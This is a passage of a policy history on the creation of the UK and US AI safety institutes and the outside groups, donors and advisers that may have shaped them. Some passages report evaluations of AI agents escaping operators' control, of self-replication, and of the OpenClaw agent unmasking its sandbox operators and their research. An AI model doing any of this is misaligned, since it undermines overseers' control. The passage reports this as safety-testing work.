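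Christiano had the closest ties. He had publicly supported effective altruism. In 2017, while he worked at OpenAI, he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. That year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy had already disclosed these relationships on its page about the grant, to which The Citizens linked. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC. Byline Times added that Christiano was on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that had received $5 million from a fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, but this has no obvious bearing on the Taskforce.

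A more relevant conflict was that Christiano advised the Taskforce while heading ARC, whose evaluations team was one of the Taskforce's partners. Even an honest adviser in that position might overrate his own group's methods. Hogarth had promised that the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy would apply to every appointment. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but the department did not respond. It could easily have said whether he stayed out of decisions about ARC, though its silence doesn't prove that he acted improperly.

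The timing weakens The Citizens' larger claim, that these people explain why the government focused on extreme risks. Sunak had publicly taken up those risks by 12 June, and Hogarth had a mandate to build a safety research team before the board existed and before Krueger's role was public. Advisers who arrived in September could reinforce that focus, but they could not have caused it unless they had influenced ministers earlier, which The Citizens did not show.

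The Lords committee warned that officials who lack technical knowledge can come to depend on a narrow group of experts, and that groupthink can distort policy even when everyone acts in good faith. It recommended that the department make outside criticism a regular part of its work, for example by appointing people to argue against its plans. When the committee asked the minister, Viscount Camrose, what the department was doing about the danger, he did not suggest any stronger safeguards. The committee's warning fits the evidence better than the charge of capture because it relies only on public facts: a small field, overlapping friendships and a board without a technical sceptic.

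Critics gained a new example in September 2026, when Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs and planned to remain chair of ARIA. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, ARIA was a customer of Anthropic, but a government department had approved the arrangement on condition that he stepped back from any business where the two roles might conflict. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Within days, Clifford announced that he was resigning from ARIA. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper, and a job he took in 2026 is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2023.

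## The Bletchley Park summit and the conversion into the AI Safety Institute

By late October 2023 the Taskforce had researchers, partner organisations and a promise of access to unreleased models, but its funding ran only until March 2025. Sunak made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute between 26 October and 2 November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### From the speech to the launch

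Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were its developers, who were also competing to build the best models fastest. He said only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He read out the May statement on extinction, which he credited to hundreds of leading AI experts, and said leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were giving the same warning.

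That quotation is the clearest sign of an outside group's work in the speech. The Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, and five months later the prime minister read it aloud while announcing a new public body. But he didn't name the center, and he based his case for action on the developers' warnings.

He also left most of the practical questions open, including whether the institute would replace the Taskforce or work beside it. The government answered them a week later in its policy paper and a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

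| | Sunak's speech, 26 October | Paper and press release, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The government "will establish" an institute | The Taskforce becomes the institute that day, permanently |
| Money | £100 million already invested in the Taskforce | The Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, on one condition |
| Remit | Test new types of AI for all risks | Testing, safety research and exchange of information; DSIT keeps the Taskforce's other tasks |
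| Leadership | No details | Hogarth and the advisory board stay; a chief executive to follow |
| Foreign partners | The institute will share its work with the world | Partnerships with the US institute and Singapore |

Sunak is unlikely to have settled all this in seven days. Ministers formally presented the paper to Parliament, and the Treasury would normally have had to agree to such a long spending promise. The government probably spent the week disclosing decisions it had already made, so anyone who influenced them would have done so before 26 October.

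Sunak announced the institute six days before the summit opened, so the summit itself came too late to persuade him. But in February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce's demonstrations at the summit and the government's discussion paper on AI risks "led to 2 important outcomes": the companies' agreement on testing, and the decision by Sunak and Donelan to put the Taskforce on a longer-term basis. Sunak may have seen some of this work in private before his announcement, and it may have impressed him.

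Under the policy paper, the UK government would pay the annual sum only if the institute could show that it still needed that much. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, did not mention this condition when he told MPs on 8 November that the institute had £100 million for two financial years and that funding would continue at that level. His figure also implies that the institute received the whole £100 million, although ministers had announced that money in April for infrastructure and public services as well as safety, and DSIT kept those other tasks.

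The narrower remit may have mattered to the researchers as much as the permanence. Hogarth had treated public-service projects as a second priority, but while the same unit was responsible for them, a new minister could have told him to put them first. After 2 November, a minister who wanted AI in hospitals would turn to a different part of DSIT.

### What the summit produced

In early October Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said about 100 people would attend, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He explained that the venue was small and the government wanted a tightly focused discussion.

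All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to produce a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. On the second day Sunak held a session with a smaller group of friendly governments and nine companies. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China attended a parallel session on the scientific report instead, because Clifford and his colleagues had judged early on that they should not negotiate security testing with Beijing.

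The testing agreement extended what Sunak had obtained in June from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gave the new institute a job that other governments and more companies had publicly accepted. The agreement was not binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, thought the summit's results were at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, he also suggested that the effort put into a two-day event showed that the prime minister was thinking partly about his legacy. If so, Sunak had his own reason to want a lasting institution, apart from any that researchers gave him.

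### The reasons officials gave to Parliament

Clifford and Mian appeared before MPs six days after the launch. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asks Mian why the institute was necessary. He gave three reasons:

- Companies were rushing to market, so their commercial interests could affect how they tested.
- Companies that tested their own models were "marking their own homework".
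- The science of evaluation was new, and research at that stage has an especially strong claim to public money.

Mian credited the phrase about homework to Sunak's closing press conference, but Hogarth had used it in September to argue for a neutral tester. The phrase is common in Britain, so it is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. The reasons for wanting a neutral tester are only slightly better evidence. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that companies would pay for measurement that suited them, but a civil servant could have reached the same view from experience of medicines or aviation.

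Clifford said that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in summer 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly by itself but with "a few external contractors". He thought this was responsible, but said that companies did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. He also said that OpenAI had faced no serious competitor at the time and would find it much harder to hold back its next model for half a year. He expected that model in 2024, with 10 to 100 times as much invested in it.

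ARC Evals was among the outside testers of GPT-4, so Clifford was citing the nonprofits' best-known work as evidence that private testing would not be enough. He objected that nonprofits lacked secret knowledge and that companies did not have to wait for them. By that reasoning, the state should take over the work and hire people who knew how to do it.

Within days of the launch, Mian, a senior official, confirmed that outside groups had supplied technical skill the government lacked. He said that before the summit the Taskforce had worked with "quite a small set of organisations", some of them very small themselves, and had relied on their expertise because it was not trying to do everything in-house. He did not suggest that they had proposed the institute.

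### Henry de Zoete and the other officials

Within government, Henry de Zoete has the best claim to have led the work. He was Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, and the UK government credits him in an official biography with leading its AI strategy, including the summit and the creation of the institute. His biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he later became a fellow, is almost the same. De Zoete probably supplied the details for both, so they are not independent sources. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised Donelan, also has a claim to be a co-founder. Both claims can be true, since de Zoete worked for the prime minister and Rajkumar for the technology secretary.

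De Zoete came from outside AI safety. He was a political adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, and later co-founded Look After My Bills, a company that moved households to cheaper energy deals. Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley investment firm that Sam Altman once ran, put money into it. If Dunn's account is right, de Zoete, who led the institute's creation, arranged for the British government to hear OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about their own models, and so had heard the case for worrying directly from developers. He may also have heard it from independent researchers.

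He could have done so before he became AI adviser. According to the official biography, he had been a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board since 2020, which would have given him a way to reach the head of the civil service. That seat also meant he was not much of an outsider, even if his main job was in business.

Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford, negotiated with countries and developers. Ollie Ilott ran the Taskforce day to day, and Mian oversaw AI policy in DSIT. Clifford, who left his post two days after the hearing, told the MPs that DSIT's staff were probably now the best-qualified civil servants in the world on the international side of AI. He was praising his own colleagues, but few other governments had tried anything similar. Hogarth credited Sunak and Donelan with the decision itself.

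Ministers chose with some care whom to quote in the launch press release. It included statements from executives at seven companies, among them Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as from five governments, the heads of the Alan Turing Institute and two technology industry groups, and two university representatives. It quoted nobody from an AI safety nonprofit. In February Hogarth added praise from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of wild speculation. The institute could appeal both to people who doubted the extreme risks and to people who feared them, because both groups wanted someone to check the risks.

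### Demonstrations, papers and advice

The most concrete outside contribution to the summit was technical work with the Taskforce. Each roundtable opened with a presentation of the Taskforce's early work, done partly with its partner organisations. Some of it concerned misuse and whether AI agents could escape their operators' control. Clifford described another demonstration, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when researchers' hints suggested that a person was working class. Mian admitted that much of the research had not been peer reviewed.

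Ministers told Parliament the next day that these demonstrations and the discussion paper had shown attendees how urgent the risks were (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 9th November 2023*, 2023). Their statement supports the idea that the Taskforce's partners affected the discussion at Bletchley. But the partners could only have affected the decision to found the institute through their work for the Taskforce in September and October.

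The UK government wrote the discussion paper and asked eight experts to comment on it, including Bengio, Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. This made the panel broader than the Taskforce's advisory board, which had no such sceptic. The paper did not necessarily represent the experts' views.

Two think tanks say they did more than comment. One is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), where Jess Whittlestone was head of AI policy. In August 2023, CLTR and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published a briefing paper to give the government a framework for its approach to AI risk (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, two of its five authors, had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

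At the end of that month, nine weeks before the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a post about its work for the event. In 2024 it reported that it was still advising policy teams across DSIT on how to regulate frontier AI. In both cases the Centre made modest claims about its access and activity.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) claimed more in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*. It said it had given "extensive advice" to British policymakers, written several memos, spoken at the summit and seconded staff to DSIT. Some of its three-month fellows had gone on to work at the institute. GovAI was also asking for donations in the report, and it expected Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, to cover most of its costs for the next two years. It therefore had every reason to mention its greatest successes. GovAI did not claim to have proposed or designed the institute,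 so it probably did neither, unless it was being discreet about its clients.

| Claim | Official evidence | How far it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Both think tanks had access to the government | Both are on the official list of organisations at the summit | Confirmed |
| GovAI lent staff to DSIT | The government thanked unnamed civil society groups for offering to second people to the institute | Likely |
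| GovAI wrote memos and gave extensive advice | None that names GovAI | Plausible, but the effect is unknown |
| CLTR advised DSIT | None that names CLTR | Plausible, but the effect is unknown |

In the policy paper, the government named the Ada Lovelace Institute and several other organisations whose work it would build on. Mian told MPs about events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. Neither the paper nor Mian mentioned the two think tanks, and nobody from them was on the panel of eight. Officials often leave out the advisers they rely on most, particularly on security, so these omissions are only mild evidence against the claims. The secondments would be the easiest to check if DSIT's successors published who came and what they worked on.

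Information sharing is one idea that connects the think tanks to the institute's design. GovAI published a proposal by Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone for a British system in which developers would share information about their foundation models. The government made information exchange one of the institute's three functions, and complained in the policy paper that developers had no clear channels for sharing what they knew with the state. Mulani and Whittlestone may well have influenced this, but the government pointed to similar arrangements in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety, and officials could have borrowed the idea from any of those fields.

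### The groups that protested

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

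They complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most, and that it had built the agenda around remote existential risks from systems made by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the government to deal with harms that people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, being refused a loan because of a postcode, or living under biometric surveillance. Kate Bell of the TUC said that the future of AI should not be up to "tech bros and politicians" alone.

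Butler put the complaint to Mian the following week. Mian replied that the reporting had been "slightly overdone" and the opposition between present and future risks exaggerated. He said models were improving so fast that some supposedly long-term risks might arrive soon, and that companies worked on bias as well as on extreme risks. On civil society, he invited the committee to look at the published list of attendees, which did not fit either camp.

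The attendee list mostly supports him. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 organisations from academia and civil society. At least six specialised in severe risks from AI or funded work on them: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, CLTR, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology also attended, as did AI Now and Mozilla, which had signed the protest.

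Mian had no good answer on why workers were not represented. The list included no trade union, although the government found places for Salesforce, Sony and Palantir, so a shortage of seats is a poor excuse. The signatories actually described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited", which was more accurate than Mian's reply or the claim that the government had shut everyone out.

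The government had also decided the topic before it chose the guests. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups in September, according to the UK government's introduction to the summit. Wider issues got separate events. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) describes a private roundtable with DSIT officials and explains that the summit's scope was limited to the safety risks of frontier AI. Clifford told MPs that bias was a safety risk, but also said the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk".

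Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. He writes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that fear of extinction dominated some of the discussions but by no means all. He worried about where governments would put their limited effort. In the early days of internet security, he recalled, governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and neglected the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. Doubts about the focus on extreme risks therefore came from a security specialist as well as from the groups that protested.

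The committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, also noted that the US institute would advise regulators on matters such as algorithmic discrimination, and asked whether the British one would too. Mian said it was too early to tell. He said existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner, could deal with harms from the use of AI, and that the gap was in frontier safety, where the government was building something new.

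Mian's distinction explains much about which outsiders gained influence. The government thought it already had institutions for present harms, so the groups concerned with those harms could offer it criticism and new demands on regulators. But it had nobody who could test a frontier model, and needed what ARC Evals and Redwood Research could offer. The protesters had more organisations behind them, including unions that represented tens of millions of workers. But several of their demands would probably have required new AI legislation, which ministers did not want, while voluntary testing required none.

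### The institute after Sunak

De Zoete left Downing Street in July 2024, when Labour won the general election, but the new government kept the institute. *Our First Year* shows that Ilott remained its director, with Jade Leung as chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute's budget is £66 million a year, above the £50 million average implied by Mian's figure of £100 million for two years. Sunak's conditional promise has therefore held, at least before inflation.

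The larger change came with the new name in February 2025, when ministers said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The emphasis had begun to shift earlier, under Sunak. The institute's first test results, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not effects on society, which the government had made one of four early priorities.

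*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in November 2025, argued that British policy had recently changed course, with major consequences for AI safety worldwide. The institute's technical work changed much less. In 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see what the agent could find out. Despite the precautions, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such research belongs to the same line of work as ARC Evals' 2023 tests.

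The safety researchers' programme outlasted the prime minister who adopted it, while the work on bias lost its place. This suggests their influence did not depend only on one politician's enthusiasm. But the security agencies also wanted to know about cyberattacks and weapons, and would have defended tests for them under any government. Research on loss of control is a better sign of the researchers' lasting influence, because the agencies had less reason to ask for it.

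The move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026 is harder to interpret. It brought the institute closer to the prime minister, to whom Blair and Hague had wanted the head of the Taskforce to report in 2023. But Burnham had abolished DSIT, so the institute had to move anyway, as did other parts of the department.

De Zoete, who now directs the institute, became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after he left Downing Street. He returned to government in March 2026 as DSIT's adviser on investment and AI and held that post until August. Under the employment rule, he was an official in 2023, at least partly an outside researcher in 2025 and an official again in 2026. Ministers had good reason to choose him regardless of his work at Oxford, because he had led the creation of the organisation he now runs.

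## The creation of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving NIST a list of tasks on AI safety. In a separate decision, his administration announced an institute on 1 November to carry them out. Vice President Kamala Harris was in London that day, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley Park. Most of the evidence about outside influence concerns the order, but a think tank could have helped write the order without suggesting an institute.

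### The order and the announcement

Biden's order gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 things to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). NIST's main tasks are in section 4.1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110*. Within 270 days, NIST had to publish guidelines for developing AI safely and start work on benchmarks for evaluating what models can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

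Section 4.1 of Biden's executive order does not mention an institute, and NIST's existing staff could have done the work. In that section, Biden told NIST to set red-teaming procedures for developers to use, not to test companies' models itself. He told the Department of Energy to build tools to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

The second decision gave NIST itself the job of testing. In *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), a fact sheet for her trip, the White House said the institute would conduct evaluations as well as write guidance.

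| | The order, section 4.1 (30 October) | The institute (1 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Biden | Harris, Raimondo and the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Decision by the administration to support NIST's tasks under the order |
| Testing | Guidance and benchmarks; red-teaming procedures for developers | The same, plus the institute's own evaluations |
| Subjects named | Cybersecurity and biosecurity, among others | Dangerous capabilities, but also algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI content |
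| Money | None | None until March 2024 |

The announcements differed on whether the institute already existed. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris said she and Biden "have established" it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) used the future tense, which was more accurate because the institute did not get a director until February 2024.

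The administration had created the institute by announcement, without a vote in Congress, so a later administration could rename or close it without congressional approval. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that Congress should authorise the agency permanently, and notes that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried to do so through a spending bill.

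The institute also started without a budget. Rumman Chowdhury, who had recently worked for the British Taskforce, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that it was an "unfunded mandate". On 5 January, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell had asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million, according to *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2024). Congress provided up to $10 million in March, which Chuck Schumer called a down payment in *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-of-Its-Kind Funding* (Senate Democrats).

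NIST was the obvious home for the institute because it had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, Biden had just given it the relevant tasks, and it was part of Raimondo's department. At Bletchley, Raimondo cited NIST's long history of producing scientific definitions and measurements (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later said that NIST's record in basic research suited a body that combined research, testing and guidance (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Chowdhury liked the choice because NIST's scientists are permanent employees, not political appointees. The main drawback was that NIST was short of money.

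### RAND's part in the order

Of the outside groups, RAND, a policy research nonprofit that had also become a partner of the British Taskforce, has the strongest claim to have influenced the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had played a key role in drafting it. Politico cited an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a summary of the story. The provisions RAND promoted included a requirement that developers of very powerful models report to the government.

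In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent RAND a letter demanding documents. He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That section contains the reporting rules and NIST's tasks.

RAND did not deny helping with the order, but it disputed the extent of its role. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements could be true if other RAND employees made the recommendations.

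Calling RAND's contribution "initial recommendations" does little to make it sound smaller. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, quoted an AI researcher who had told Politico that helping officials draft their own priorities differs from being the first to recommend key provisions, which the researcher called an "influence operation". The distinction is sound, although the term is a loaded one for something think tanks do openly all the time. A group that suggests a rule has more influence over policy than one that edits its wording, and RAND says it made suggestions.

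Cruz also compared the order with Senate testimony that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had given on 19 September 2023, and said the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when RAND may already have been working with the White House, so he could have been recommending things that officials had already decided to do. The plan for licensing advanced AI that Alstott sent to congressional staff in April 2023 is a better test because it came earlier. Biden required reports from developers but not licences.

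RAND had access to policymakers. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, Matheny on technology and national security until June 2022. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records Matheny's testimony at a hearing on 22 June 2023. He and his staff were outside researchers when Biden signed the order, but the previous month Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company. RAND said it had reviewed the post for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

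One detail in the order suggests that somebody close to AI safety research helped write it. Until NIST issued its guidance, developers had to report any tests they had done on certain dangers, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". ARC Evals specialised in testing for this, but RAND, a developer or an official who had read the published papers could also have suggested including it.

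RAND may well have helped write NIST's tasks, since they are in the section it worked on most, but that is an inference. None of this shows that RAND proposed the institute.

Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND add little to the case. It gave $5.5 million for work on AI in April 2023, $10 million for biosecurity in May and another $10.5 million in October, a total of $26 million, and Matheny could decide how to spend it. The last gift came in the same month as the executive order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy says Matheny spent that gift on a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift, was also on Anthropic's board. These ties gave RAND good reason to disclose exactly what it had sent the White House, but they are not evidence that a donor or Anthropic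 chose the wording.

### The House committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to make through the new institute. They included the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

They objected first to how NIST was choosing whom to fund. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said that NIST had told committee staff on 2 November, the day after the institute was announced, that it intended to fund two outside groups. There was no apparent competition and no public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

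The members also doubted the quality of AI safety research. They complained that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about its scope and definitions (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). They wanted NIST to award the money openly, hold the recipients to normal scientific standards and brief the committee on its plans.

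The members did not name either group. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two unnamed sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. The letter's footnotes give this some support, listing a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that the members meant RAND.

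RAND did not respond to Politico's questions about a partnership. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson would not say whether NIST had named RAND at the November briefing. NIST's response is consistent with the committee's account, because the agency could have intended to fund RAND in November and reconsidered after members complained.

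If Politico's sources were right, NIST had picked RAND as a partner almost as soon as the institute existed, and the two had probably been talking before the announcement. That would be good evidence that RAND had access to NIST, but much weaker evidence about why the institute existed. NIST had more work than it could do alone and, like the British Taskforce, had to look for help in a small field.

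### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows such arrangements. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that more than a dozen AI fellows were working in important congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

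The fellows are more plausibly connected with the institute's first funding than with its creation. Of the four senators who asked for the $10 million, Young, Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow in their office in autumn 2023. The Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, had hired a former fellow full-time.

But these senators would have been the most likely to write such a letter anyway. Young, Heinrich and Rounds were Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, and Cantwell's committee deals with science and technology. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide to the Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under the supervision of senior staff. These offices had reason to play down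 the fellows' role, but there is no direct evidence that a fellow suggested or drafted the request.

The House Science Committee also had a Horizon fellow, yet its leaders sent NIST the letter that attacked AI safety research. This makes it harder to attribute the senators' request to a fellow's presence.

The case is weaker still for the creation of the institute. Politico listed AI fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, but none at the Commerce Department, NIST or the White House. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. An Open Philanthropy document from 2022 said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they need not share any particular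 worldview. The programme may therefore have attracted people with similar concerns without telling them what to do.

The White House also recruited from organisations that Open Philanthropy supported. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while in the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so his government salary did not come from a donor.

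Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner connected him mainly with the policy of restricting chip exports to China. It also noted that his ties to CSET did not mean that the centre or its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

### The dispute over donors

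Republican critics later made broader claims about the funding of AI policy. In 2024 Cruz argued that policy staff recruited under the 1970 law might be serving their organisations' funders instead of the public. In his letter to RAND he described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That was wrong, because most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, so the worry about a conflict of interest had some basis.

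In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that a few philanthropists had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

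Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks". It said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. In 2023, a spokesperson had told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the organisation, its funders or its grantees acted for financial gain. Moskovitz had promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

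Sacks's claim was about public opinion, and the administration had created the institute without a public campaign or a vote in Congress. Cruz's claims are more relevant because they are about people who advised the government, but he had no evidence that donors had asked for an institute or that anyone they paid had persuaded Raimondo to create one.

The critics were right that donors had helped decide whose expertise was available, as in Britain. RAND had money to study AI risks, and CSET employed people whom the White House wanted to hire. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally employ their own experts and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. However, the same donors had funded licensing advocates, whose main demand Biden did not adopt, so looking only at the ideas that succeeded would exaggerate the donors' power.

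### Anthropic and the other developers

Developers had been asking for a stronger NIST before the order. In an April 2023 memo, Anthropic called for $15 million for the agency's work on measuring AI and setting standards. VentureBeat reported that the company published the memo two days after a congressional hearing on the Commerce Department's budget, and described the idea as "shovel-ready", meaning Congress could act on it at once.

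Anthropic's memo came six months before the order and proposed work close to what NIST later had to do. It also fitted what Anthropic's Jack Clark had proposed with Jess Whittlestone in 2021. But Anthropic asked for more money for existing work, and Congress did not provide $15 million for the institute. NIST had also published its framework on AI risks before the memo, so officials had little need for Anthropic to tell them that the agency could work on AI.

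Developers had much better access than most nonprofits. Harris met the heads of leading companies in May 2023, and by Dunn's account OpenAI and Anthropic executives had also warned the White House about their own models. In July, developers made voluntary commitments that included testing. Raimondo, who had helped obtain them, said at Bletchley that the order built on these commitments. Developers' influence on the policy that led to the institute is therefore well documented, but the idea that they asked for a separate institute is a guess.

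AI companies had good reasons to accept a safety institute. It would not be a regulator, and a common set of tests might save them from conflicting demands. Raimondo also needed their help. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) reports that she told the audience at Bletchley, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." She invited companies and academics to join a consortium to work with the institute.

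### Raimondo and the White House

The Commerce Department headed its press release "At the Direction of President Biden", and TIME also reported that the White House had set up the institute. Raimondo announced it at the summit, and her department housed it. This shows who had the authority to create the institute, but not who first suggested it. Raimondo is a strong candidate, since she had worked on the developers' commitments and on a code of conduct for the G7, and the institute gave her department a larger role in AI.

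Kelly, then at the White House, described herself to CSIS as "one of the driving forces behind the AI executive order", and an administration official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning. But the press release on her appointment credited her mainly with the order's domestic provisions on competition, privacy, workers and consumers, and with discussions with allies, so she may have had little to do with the technical parts of section 4.

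Harris's influence is easier to see in the institute's planned work. In her London speech she said that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but then asked whether, when an elderly man lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, that was not "existential for him". She wanted the term AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risks. The fact sheet for her trip listed guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's jobs.

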